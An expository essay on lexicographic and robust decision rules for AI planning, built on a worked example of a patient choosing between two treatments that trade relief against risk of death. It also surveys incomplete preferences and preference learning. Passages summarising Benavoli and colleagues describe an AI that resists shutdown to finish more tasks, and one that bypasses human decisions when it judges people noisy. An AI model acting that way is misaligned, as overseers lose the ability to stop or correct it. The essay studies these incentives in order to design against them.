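Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries a utility needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which two are enough. They assume that one outcome, here death, satisfies an axiom called Safety First. For any lotteries X and Y that cannot lead to death, and any ε above 0,

ε · death + (1 − ε)X is worse than Y.

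X can be certain relief, Y certain pain, and ε one in a billion. Completeness, transitivity and independence hold for all lotteries, and continuity holds among lotteries that don't include death.

Under these assumptions, the treatment with the higher chance of survival is always better, and the benefits to survivors matter only if the chances are exactly equal. For example, A and B share a 0.1% risk of death, and by Independence, removing it from both leaves their order unchanged. B then carries no risk, while A still carries a risk of about 0.4%, so B is better by Safety First.

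The utility of a safe outcome is (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility, and the utility of death is (−1, 0). For a lottery with a probability α of survival, this gives

u = (α − 1, α × the expected v of survivors).

Treatment A therefore scores (−0.005, 0.80) and B scores (−0.001, 0.50). B wins on the first entry, and relief never comes into it.

For decisions over time, Shakerinava and colleagues add Memorylessness, a version of the condition that past events never reverse a preference about what comes next. It also allows for events, such as death, that make the future irrelevant. If a non-final step e comes before a future τ, the utility is

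u(e, then τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ)).

Here r(e) is the reward for the step, γ(e) is a multiplier like a discount factor, and 1 + u₁(τ) is the chance of surviving the future. If a patient has a good week worth 1 point before taking B, and γ is 1, the utility is (−0.001, 0.999 × 1 + 0.50) = (−0.001, 1.499).

The good week counts for only 0.999 because this formula gives every history that ends in death the same utility, (−1, 0). Dying after twenty good years is then as bad as dying tomorrow. Few patients would agree, and every patient eventually dies, so a designer would have to define the unsafe outcome narrowly, for example as a death that the treatment causes within 90 days.

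### Planning with two priorities

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a lexicographic decision process can have an optimal policy that never randomises, stays the same over time and is best from every starting state. The planner first finds the highest attainable first entry in each state and discards every action that falls short of it. The remaining policies are equally good on the first entry. This leaves an ordinary MDP with a single reward, which has an optimal policy of this kind. For longer vectors, the planner repeats the process for each entry.

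With a limit on risk, unlike with lexicographic priorities, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the process starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic priorities satisfy and limits on risk violate.

Their proof assumes that every multiplier is below 1, but the formula above carries the chance of survival from step to step with a multiplier of 1, so strictly the theorem doesn't cover their safety example. This gap looks easy to close. If treatment ends after a fixed number of steps, a planner can work backwards and apply the two priorities in turn, as long as the state includes how many steps remain. In an open-ended process, a policy that uses only the lowest-risk actions still achieves the lowest possible risk, so the second stage works as before if later benefits are discounted. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic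 Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) prunes actions in the same way when the first aim is to stay safe.

### Four designs for the same patient

A designer who wants to protect the patient from death can choose a finite penalty, a limit on risk, a strict priority or a priority with slack. Slack is the amount the system may give up on the higher priority to do better on a lower one. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib built it into a planning algorithm in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) and tested the algorithm on semi-autonomous driving. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a version in which the system keeps every policy that scores within ε of the best available on the first objective, then picks from these the one that scores highest on the next objective.

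The table shows what each design recommends if the patient must take one treatment and if the patient can instead stay in pain at no risk. It leaves out random choices between treatments.

| Design | Setting | A or B? | A, B or no treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | L = 50 | A | A |
| Finite penalty | L = 100 | B | B |
| Limit on risk | At most 0.3% | B | B |
| Strict priority | None needed | B | No treatment |
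| Priority with slack | 0.2 percentage points | B | B |
| Priority with slack | 0.45 percentage points | A | B |

In the last row, adding the option of no treatment changes the recommendation from A to B, even though the patient doesn't take that option. Without it, the lowest risk is B's 0.1%, so the system allows risks up to 0.55%. When the patient can go untreated, the lowest risk is zero and the system allows only 0.45%, which rules out A. A finite penalty can't cause this change, because each treatment's score doesn't depend on the other options.

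Slack and limits are closely related. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that a constrained MDP can be rewritten as a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack. When A and B are the only treatments, a slack of 0.2 points has the same effect as a limit of 0.3%. If random choices are possible, slack also violates independence, because it ranks the same coin toss above B.

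*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another hybrid, in which improving an objective beyond a set level brings no further benefit. With the level set at a 0.3% risk of death, the system would treat all risks below 0.3% as equal and choose among the treatments that meet it by how much relief they give. If every treatment were riskier than that, the system would choose the safest, whereas a plain limit would rule them all out.

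Shakerinava and colleagues compare penalties, limits and strict priorities on a route-planning problem in which a path to the target can be shorter if it cuts through an unsafe region. The penalty can produce the shortcut, and so can any limit that allows some time in the region. A limit of zero and a strict priority both produce the detour, because a completely safe path exists. When A and B are the only options, neither is completely safe, so a limit of zero rules out both, while a strict priority still recommends B.

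### Tiny differences in risk

Under a strict priority, B would also be recommended if its risk of death were 0.4999% and A's were 0.5%. The patient would give up 30 percentage points of relief to reduce the risk of death by one in a million. Nobody can measure such a small difference reliably, so errors in the estimates can determine the recommendation.

Suppose A and B both have a true death risk of 0.1%, and a hospital estimates each risk from 10,000 patients. It should expect about 10 deaths per treatment, but the two counts would be equal only about 9% of the time. In about 45% of such trials, A would have more deaths purely by chance, and the system would recommend B, even though A is just as safe and far more effective. A bigger trial wouldn't help, because with a million patients per treatment the counts would be equal less than 1% of the time, and A would still have more deaths in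 almost half the trials.

The effect of a finite penalty scales with the difference in risk. If A had 11 deaths in 10,000 and B had 9, the gap would be 0.02 percentage points. At L = 100, that would lower A's score by 0.02 relative to B's, and A would still lead by 0.28. Slack also keeps a gap this small from determining the recommendation, but a tiny error can still flip the recommendation when the gap is close to the tolerance.

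### When a large penalty gives the same choices

A finite penalty can reproduce a strict priority if the benefits are bounded and any nonzero difference in risk is at least some minimum size. Suppose the expected benefit of every treatment lies between 0 and 1, any two risks of death are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, and the penalty for death is L. Choosing the riskier of two treatments can then gain at most 1 point of benefit, but it adds at least 0.001 × L to the expected penalty. If L is above 1,000, the added penalty always exceeds the gain, so the safer treatment scores higher. If the risks are equal, the penalties cancel and the treatment with the greater benefit scores higher, as it would under a strict priority.

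Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, generalise this calculation to processes with many steps. They look for a penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as possible whatever the other rewards are, provided those stay within a known range. For ranges like the patient's, the size of their penalty is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C.

D is the largest expected number of steps before the process ends. C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, there is a state in which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs. For the patient, rewards range from 0 to 1, D is 1 and C is 0.004, so the penalty is 250.

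They also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which is too strong because any L above 75 already leads to B. But a designer who knows only the range of the benefits, and not that A's advantage is 0.30, would need the penalty of 250. The formula requires C to be above zero, so it doesn't apply when two policies are equally safe everywhere.

C and D are usually unknown during learning, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues' program estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has encountered so far. This means experts don't have to supply a number, but the estimate also ignores how bad users think the unsafe outcome is. The resulting penalty enforces a strict priority and may be far above the patient's own L. At L = 1,000, a patient would turn down guaranteed relief if it came with a 0.1% risk of death.

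The required penalty also depends on how soon the harm arrives. In the framework of *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an unsafe state lasts for ever and costs C points at every step (this C is a penalty, not the measure of control above). Suppose safe actions never lead to harm and unsafe ones lead to it within H steps. Then safe actions always have the higher value if

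C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough for harm within 10 steps, but harm within 500 steps requires about 151. A designer who tests only for immediate harm could easily set the penalty too low.

### Why not just use a penalty?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue for strict priorities using the shutdown problem, which is how to design an AI system that does useful work but never resists being switched off. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in utility are infinitely larger than others.) They first consider a fixed bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction, which works for a single task if the bonus is larger than the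 most the task's value can vary. But the values of many tasks add up. If each task is worth 1 point, a bonus of 10 is not enough to stop a system that could complete eleven more tasks by staying on. An infinite bonus would make it impossible to compare tasks with each other, so Benavoli and colleagues put obedience in the first entry of a vector and the tasks in the second.

This proves that no finite bonus works for every possible number of tasks. A designer who knows the maximum number can still calculate a large enough bonus. Discounting also caps the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of 1-point tasks is worth only 100 points now. Shakerinava and colleagues similarly concede that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment.

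Environments and reward functions often change, though. Suppose a designer sets the penalty for death at 1,000 because benefits lie between 0 and 1. A colleague later changes the benefit to 1 point for each pain-free day but leaves the penalty alone. Ten years of relief are now worth about 3,650 points, and the system will accept up to a 78% risk of death for them. Because of this danger, Zhao advises against relying on penalties alone for hard clinical exclusions. Zhao adds that a limit on expected harm may also be insufficient when a rare violation is severe, and suggests restricting individual actions and giving clinicians authority over the system.

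A rule about actions is easier to apply strictly than a rule about outcomes. If a patient has a recorded severe allergy to a drug, the designer can delete that drug from the list of actions. The planner then cannot choose it, whatever the reward values, and nobody has to estimate a probability of death. The record may be wrong, which is one reason for a clinician to make the final decision. Benavoli and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They concede that a literal rule of "do not kill" might stop a robot from driving at all, because any drive could cause a fatal accident, but they consider shutdown more tractable because the instruction is relatively clear.

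### Small risks of death in ordinary life

Driving illustrates the main objection to strict priorities. Smith observes that many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, even though the trip could kill someone. If avoiding a death always came first, no number of headaches would justify the trip.

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that each way of applying a strict priority to uncertain outcomes fails. If any probability of the forbidden outcome counts, the rule is absurdly demanding, because almost every action has some chance of leading to it. If only certainty counts, the rule almost never applies. A threshold in between can allow two actions separately but forbid them together. For example, a threshold of 0.3% would let a patient take either of two treatments for unrelated conditions that each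 carry a 0.2% risk of death, but not both, even if each is well worth its risk.

Slack has the same problem when a system applies it separately to each decision. Ten decisions that each add 0.2 percentage points of risk add about 2 points in total. Applying the slack once to the whole policy avoids this, but the designer then has to decide how long a period the policy covers.

Smith explores ignoring negligible risks. The system would drop every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, rescale the remaining probabilities and compare the vectors. This permits the drive to the pharmacy, but the answer can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million pills, one of them poisoned, and a threshold of 1 in 5 million. The system allows giving a random pill from the pile to a friend with a headache. If ten pills are poisoned, the risk is 1 in a million,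 which is above the threshold. But if each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the system ignores all ten.

The same problem could lead a system to recommend Treatment A. Suppose the threshold is 0.3%, and half of A's 0.5% risk of death comes from bleeding and half from infection. A system that lists the two causes separately ignores both, because each has a risk of only 0.25%, and recommends A, while a system that lists "death" once recommends B. Smith proposes calling a risk negligible when the outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, instead of sufficiently improbable. A designer would then need a way to measure abnormality.

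Everyday risk-taking doesn't prove that refusing all risk of death is irrational. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson considers someone who crosses a street again to pick up a dropped £5 note. Some people do this, but that doesn't mean rationality requires it, and they may not have thought of the danger.

Stefánsson also gives an argument against the refusal that doesn't use independence. It uses a scale of outcomes from full relief down to death, in steps so small that each outcome is only slightly worse than the last. It assumes that the patient would accept some gamble between slightly less pain and slightly more, and that whenever the bad outcome in a gamble gets one step worse, a sufficiently higher chance of the good outcome makes up for it. Worsening the bad outcome one step at a time eventually reaches death, so the patient accepts some risk of death for a chance of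 slightly less pain. To avoid this conclusion, the patient must say that at some point on the scale, no improvement in the odds can compensate for one more step. Stefánsson shows that such a boundary is consistent, but it has to separate outcomes that otherwise seem close.

On average, patients seem willing to trade even the risk of death against the risk of severe disability. In *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia*, a survey of 307 adults with an irregular heart rhythm, participants would accept an extra percentage point of risk of severe disability in return for a 0.36-point lower risk of death. They therefore treated severe disability as a little over a third as bad as death. This rate is an average, so some individuals may still refuse to trade.

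*Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* surveyed patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, about CAR-T, a treatment that uses modified immune cells. One group traded benefits against risks. To gain two more years without a relapse, they would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from treatment, if limitations on daily activity were minor. Another group mainly tried to minimise that risk. Giving strict priority to avoiding death from treatment would misrepresent the first group. It may fit the second, but choices among the treatments on offer can't show that these patients would still refuse a treatment if its benefit were much larger or its risk much smaller.

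Shakerinava and colleagues consider lexicographic objectives appropriate only where goals cannot be traded off, and accept that such cases may be less common in practice. They suggest using them to keep an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment for running it safely, or to put reaching a goal ahead of saving time. For a patient who wants the lowest risk that treatment allows, a strict priority and any L above 75 both select B. The two designs lead to different choices if a new treatment has a slightly higher risk than B and far more relief, and the designer would then have to ask whether the patient still wants B.

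## What if the user cannot say which option is better?

Many patients would accept some risk of death for relief but cannot say how much. Suppose one of them has thought about A and B for a week and still cannot choose. The patient may be indifferent, with an L of exactly 75. They may have a definite preference, for example with an L of 50, but nobody has asked a question that would show it. Or they may have no settled preference, because the things they care about only narrow L to somewhere between 20 and 100.

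If the patient is indifferent between the options, the system can choose one at random. If the patient has a definite preference but can't say what it is, the system can look for it by asking more questions. If the preference is unsettled, more questions may only produce answers that the patient makes up on the spot.

Unsettled preferences violate the completeness axiom. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard for them. Hamidi and Deacon note that Bowling and colleagues themselves say it excludes incomparable virtues such as justice and mercy. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give the example of one treatment that adds 20 years of life at 70% quality and another that adds 15 years at 90%. The first is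 worth 14 QALYs and the second 13.5, but a patient might still be unable to state a clear preference.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the patient's values support every L from 20 to 100. Treatment A is better at the low end of this range and treatment B at the high end, so neither is better overall. To find out whether they are equally good, a researcher can improve B slightly to B+, which has a 51% chance of relief, a 48.9% chance of no relief and the same 0.1% risk of death.

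| L | A | B | B+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 75 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.435 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

B+ beats B by 0.01 at every L, so if A and B were equally good, B+ would also have to beat A. It does not, because A leads B+ by 0.29 − 0.004L, which is positive for every L below 72.5. The improvement only lowers the value of L at which A loses its lead, from 75 to 72.5. A and B are therefore not equally good, even though neither is better.

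Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it to the 1950s and gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and improving the legal career slightly does not make it seem better than the musical one.

B would be better than A at every L in the range if it relieved more than 72% of patients, and worse at every L if it relieved fewer than 40%. The gap between these figures shows how unsettled the preference is. Karni and Vierø measure incompleteness in a similar way, by the range of guaranteed payments that a person ranks neither above nor below a gamble. In a standard gamble, this patient would accept a risk of death below about 1% for otherwise certain relief, refuse a risk above about 4.8%, and be undecided in between.

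The test rules out indifference, but not a definite preference that the patient has trouble recognising. Someone whose L is 50 prefers A to both B and B+, but might still hesitate over both choices because an L of 50 is hard to tell from an L of 100.

### A set of utility functions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that people may not always be able to compare two alternatives. They suggested that a theory allowing for this would give utility many dimensions, but did not develop one. Aumann's theory keeps a single utility function. A preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility does not imply a preference. L = 50 gives such a function for the patient. It correctly scores B+ above B, but it also scores A above B by 0.10, even though the patient does not prefer A to B, and the user cannot tell this from the score alone. In a correction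 with the same title, Aumann (1964) withdrew one theorem as originally stated and showed that it holds under stronger assumptions.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) replaces the single function with a set. In a 2002 draft, they prove that transitive preferences satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

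X ≿ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U.

For the patient, U contains one function for each L from 20 to 100. A system needs to check only L = 20 and L = 100, because one treatment's advantage over another is linear in L. If B+ beats B at both values, it also beats B at every value in between. For the same reason, adding L = 50 to a set that already contains 20 and 100 does not change the result of the comparison.

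At the edge of the undecided region, some functions in the set can give a tie. If B relieved exactly 72% of patients, it would tie with A at L = 20 and beat it at every higher L, so the patient would prefer B. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) proves that analysts can choose the set so that every function in it gives the preferred option a strictly higher score. Here they could do this by leaving out the two end points of the range for L.

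Each option has a list of scores, as under a strict priority, but it ranks above another option only if it does at least as well on every score.

The user may also be unsure about the probabilities. A patient may doubt whether a 0.5% risk of death applies to someone their age, which is a different problem from not knowing how bad death is. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* covers both with a set of pairs, each containing a probability distribution and a utility function.

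### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument shows. Some conclude that A and B are incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. Ruth Chang argues that such options may instead be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, but their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. If such a small step cannot turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo. For the patient, the series would lower B's relief rate one point at a time until it fell below 40%,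 where A is clearly better.

John Broome and others think that "better" is vague. It can be indeterminate whether A is better than B, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome also argues that this vagueness rules out incomparability, but his argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. It is also possible that A and B are fully comparable but the patient doesn't know enough to compare them.

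A set of utility functions is compatible with all these views. Someone who thinks that "better" is vague can treat each L from 20 to 100 as one way of making it precise. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two options are on a par if it is rational to prefer either one, so the same range could contain the values of L that a rational patient may have. On any of these views, though, it is hard to believe that the range has sharp ends, because a patient who cannot say whether L is 50 or 100 probably cannot say whether 19 is too low.

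The views differ more over what makes a choice reasonable. Amartya Sen holds that people may choose any option as long as no other option is better, so they may choose either A or B. Chang requires some positive relation between the options, so a choice could be justified if they are on a par but not if they are incomparable.

Sen's rule can leave a patient worse off after a series of choices. A patient with an appointment for B+ could switch to A, because neither is better, and later from A to B. The rule allows both switches, but B is worse than B+ at every L. Broome replies that choosing A over B+ means also choosing it over anything worse than B+, so a patient who now wants B has to disown the earlier choice. A decision-support system could prevent such a sequence by recording which treatments the patient has turned down.

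The philosopher Caspar Hare raises a puzzle about chance. Let A+ be a version of A with 81% relief. Suppose one plan gives the patient A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. A second plan gives B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the patient cannot say which plan gave the better treatment. Yet Hare thinks the first plan is better, and comparing expected utilities supports this, because the first plan's is 0.01 higher at every L.

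### Does choosing reveal a preference?

The patient's eventual choice of A, B or nothing does not settle which they prefer, but a pattern of choices can help. *Indifference or indecisiveness* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) relaxes a standard consistency condition on choice and shows that observers may then be able to tell an indifferent person from an undecided one. Suppose the patient always picks B+ over B, but one day picks A over B+ and another day picks B over A. If these were settled preferences, they would be circular. If A and B were equally good to the patient, they would have picked B+ over A. Being undecided between A and both versions of B would explain all three choices. A mistake would too, so an observer needs to see the choices more than once.

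The objection also assumes that people reveal the same preference however they are asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites an experiment in which 48% of 104 people picked a particular option when asked to choose directly, but only 12% of 170 favoured it in a matching task, where people adjust one quantity until two options seem equally good. A bias in one of the procedures may explain the gap, but we would also expect it if many of these people had no clear preference.

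Researchers can let people decline to choose, but people's responses can still be inconsistent. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) counts it as a violation of transitivity when someone chooses X over Y and Y over Z but declines to choose between X and Z.

Users could also be allowed to pick several options. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, had 138 people choose from 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who picked everything on the menu that counted for payment received a random item from it, so people with a favourite had a reason to leave the others out. Participants picked both items from two-item menus 16% of the time. A model of utility maximisation fitted 100 participants reasonably well, and 83% of those were indifferent between at least two items. However, the design treats picking everything as indifference, and an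 undecided patient might also pick both options. Improving one option slightly and asking again would help to distinguish indifference from indecision.

### What forced choices teach a learning system

People who compare pairs of answers from a language model to provide training data usually have to name a winner. Benavoli and colleagues ask what a system learns from such data if the person has two utility functions. They assume that the person takes a weighted average of the two whenever they conflict, and that the weight varies at random from one choice to the next. The chance of choosing X over Y is then approximately

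Φ( d / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where d₁ and d₂ are X's leads under the two functions, d is its lead at the average weight, τ measures how much the weight varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Choices waver most when the two functions strongly disagree. A system that assumes a single utility function will take this for noise or irrationality, although the person has made no mistake.

Suppose the patient's two functions have L = 20 and L = 100, with equal weights on average and τ = 0.16. A scores 0.22 higher than B under one function and 0.10 lower under the other, so d is 0.06 and the patient picks A 88% of the time. B+ scores 0.01 higher than B under both, so the patient should always pick B+ over B.

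Suppose a system fits the Bradley-Terry model to these choices, and the patient has picked B+ over B 99% of the time, with an occasional slip. Since a lead of only 0.01 produced such consistent choices, the system will infer that the patient makes very few errors. It will then treat the patient's unsettled preference between A and B as near-indifference, because the patient picked A only 88% of the time. This puts L at about 74. With that L, the system will predict that the patient picks A over B+ only 7% of the time, when the true figure is 84%. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) develops criteria for when random choices can come from indifference and when they can come from indecision.

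Benavoli and colleagues mainly study whether an AI system stays under human supervision. In their model, the system can act, do nothing or let the person decide. If the system is certain what the person wants and the person's choices look noisy, letting the person decide is never the best option, because the system expects the person to make errors. If people can answer "I cannot compare these", the false noise disappears, and letting a rational person decide is at least as good as acting or doing nothing. Forced choices alone do not guarantee the harmful result, because the system must also be certain what the person wants.

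The extra answer also lets a system learn more than one utility function. Benavoli and colleagues simulated a person who chose every option that was best under at least one of two functions. From 100 such choices, their program recovered how each function ordered the options, but not how far apart it placed them. A system would need to include lotteries with stated odds to learn the patient's range of L.

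Some people may say they cannot tell which option is better because the two are too close. They should struggle most with B and B+, which are only 0.01 apart, while a person torn between two utility functions finds that comparison easy. Patients may also say they cannot compare two treatments because they want to avoid a painful decision, a motive the model leaves out.

### Sets of weights in practice

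In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) applied this approach to the marmorkrebs, an invasive crayfish that reproduces by cloning. It turned up in Sweden in November 2012. Twelve were removed at once, but the following spring managers did not know whether any were left. An expert scored six possible responses from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) on harm to other species, duration of harm, feasibility and cost, in that order.

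| Response | Scores if no crayfish remain | Chance of eradication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing and inform the public | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0% | Undecided |
| Fish them out | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5–25% | Undecided |
| Drain the water and remove by hand | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 30–50% | Undecided |
| Drain, dredge and sieve | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 40–70% | Dropped second |
| Drain and use a biocide | 2, 2, 1, 2 | 100% | Dropped first |
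| Drain and raise the pH | 2, 1, 2, 3 | 70–80% | Dropped first |

If crayfish survive, the first two scores fall to 1.

To find the weights, the expert answered questions like those in a standard gamble, but gave a range instead of an indifference point. For example, the expert chose a sure one-step increase in harm to other species over a 60% risk of a two-step drop in feasibility, but preferred the gamble once the risk fell to 35%. Between those figures the expert stated no preference. Two similar questions gave ranges of 40–50% and 4–10%. Combining the ends of the three ranges produces eight sets of weights. Cost receives 1–4% of the weight in every set, and each other attribute receives 25–39%. The questions were conceptually difficult even with an on-screen explanation of lotteries, and Sahlin and colleagues recommend a facilitator.

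They also used ranges for the probabilities, including a 10–90% prior chance that crayfish were still present. They calculated the lowest and highest expected utility of each response and dropped any response whose highest value was below another's lowest. This removed the biocide and the pH treatment. Repeating the comparison for each extreme combination of prior and detection probabilities also removed dredging. Of the three remaining responses, fishing had the best worst case. The managers had done nothing, and no more of the crayfish had been seen in Sweden when the study appeared.

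This rule leaves more undecided than unanimity does, because it can compare one option's worst score under one set of weights with another's best score under a different set. Over the patient's range of L, for example, B scores between 0.40 and 0.48 and B+ between 0.41 and 0.49. These intervals overlap, so the rule could not rank B+ above B. It also fails to eliminate doing nothing, although fishing is better under every set of weights as long as crayfish may be present, since it has identical scores and some chance of removing any that remain. The choice between fishing and draining really is undecided, because draining scores higher under some combinations of weights and probabilities and fishing under others.

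All eight sets of weights also reflect the expert's judgement that feasibility matters a great deal. Under every set, doing nothing when crayfish are certainly present scores higher than using a biocide that certainly eradicates them. Managers who would consider an established population a disaster might reject that ranking, and if their weights were included, the biocide might not be ruled out.

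## How should a system choose when it knows the numbers only roughly?

Suppose the patient would accept a 1% risk of death for otherwise certain relief but would refuse a 4.8% risk. L then lies roughly between 20 and 100. The same range earlier described a patient with unsettled preferences. Here the patient has a definite L within the range, but the system doesn't know its value.

Regan and Boutilier use the term "feasible reward set" for the reward functions that fit everything known about the user. The set can be limited by an expert's prior bounds or by the user's answers or observed behaviour. Here the set contains one function for each L from 20 to 100. Treatment A is better at one end of the range and treatment B at the other, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them.

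### Three rules

Write V(π, r) for the value of policy π under reward function r, and R for the reward set. The maximin rule picks the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [min over r in R of V(π, r)].

Minimax regret looks at what the user could lose by following the advice. The regret of a policy under r is its shortfall from the best policy for that r, and the rule makes the largest regret as small as possible:

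min over π of max over r in R of [V*(r) − V(π, r)], where V*(r) is the highest value that any policy has under r.

A Bayesian system puts a prior on the reward set, which is a probability distribution saying how likely each reward function is, and maximises the average value:

max over π of E[V(π, r)].

The table applies all three to the patient. The last column uses a uniform prior, under which every L from 20 to 100 is equally likely.

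| Treatment | Value at L = 20 | Value at L = 100 | Worst value | Largest regret | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Maximin picks B, while minimax regret and the uniform prior pick A.

Maximin guarantees the user that B is worth at least 0.40, whatever L turns out to be. The rule is also easy to compute, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains. If there are finitely many possible reward functions, a linear program can find the highest t for which some policy has a value of at least t under every one of them. This works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards.

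Maximin ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose A relieved 89% of patients instead of 80%. Its lead over B at L = 20 would grow to 0.31, but at L = 100 it would still trail by 0.01, so maximin would still pick B. Grand-Clément also proves that when the reward set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the best guaranteed value equals the lowest value of V*(r) in the set. For the patient, that value is 0.40, at L = 100. The system therefore plans as though L were 100, and the patient's refusal of the 4.8% risk has no effect on its advice.

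Minimax regret takes both ends of the range into account. It penalises a treatment at a given L only if the other would have been better for a patient with that L. A patient who takes A can be sure that B would not have been better by more than 0.10. Regan and Boutilier trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

One objection is that a treatment's regret depends on which other treatments are available. Suppose L lies between 20 and 140. The largest regret is 0.26 for A and 0.22 for B, so the system recommends B. Now suppose another treatment is available, with 88% relief and a 0.6% risk of death. It would be the best choice at L = 20, which raises B's largest regret to 0.28. The largest regret is still 0.26 for A and is 0.32 for the new treatment, so the system now recommends A. Adding a treatment that the system does not recommend has changed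 its choice between A and B. Priorities with slack had the same defect.

Minimax regret can also favour a compromise. The treatment with 60% relief and a 0.3% risk of death, which Vamplew and colleagues' argument was meant to defend, is not the best choice at any L. But if L lies between 20 and 130, its largest regret is 0.16, compared with 0.22 for both A and B. A patient who wants to avoid a large mistake and doesn't want to choose by coin toss has a reason to take it. A Bayesian system would never recommend it, because averaging over L gives the same result as knowing that L equals its mean.

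This property makes the Bayesian rule simple to apply, because a planner can replace each uncertain utility with its mean and solve the problem as usual, as Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) point out in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. They propose taking the prior from databases of other patients' utilities, with separate clusters if the population contains groups with very different values. Their example is prenatal testing, which detects conditions such as Down's syndrome but raises the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often used one utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing all women over 35. In the researchers' model, the best choice depended considerably on how the woman felt about each outcome.

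A prior drawn from other people can still be wrong for someone with unusual values, and a few extreme answers can dominate the mean. If 95% of earlier patients had L = 40 and 5% had L = 1,000, the mean would be 88, and the system would recommend B to a new patient even though A suits 95% of patients like them. A single respondent who refused every risk would have an infinite L, which would make the mean infinite. The prior also has no obvious meaning for a patient whose preferences are unsettled, because that patient has no true L.

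Rules that use only the reward set don't need a prior, but they depend heavily on the set's limits. Minimax regret switches from A to B when the upper limit on L passes 130. A patient who cannot tell an L of 50 from one of 100 is unlikely to know whether that limit should be 120 or 140. The Bayesian rule is less sensitive to the limits if the prior puts little probability near them.

### Leaving the choice to chance

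A random choice can lower the largest regret further. If the system gives A with probability x, the expected regret is 0.22(1 − x) at L = 20 and 0.10x at L = 100. The two are equal, at about 0.07, when x = 0.69. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) reports the same pattern when the uncertainty is about a treatment's effect rather than the patient's values. When the data do not show which option is better, minimax regret leads to randomising.

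Maximin can also require randomising. Grand-Clément's example has two actions and two possible reward functions, each of which assigns 1 to a different action and 0 to the other. Choosing either action for certain guarantees only 0, while tossing a coin guarantees an average of one half. For the patient, maximin selects B without randomising, because L = 100 is the worst case for both treatments.

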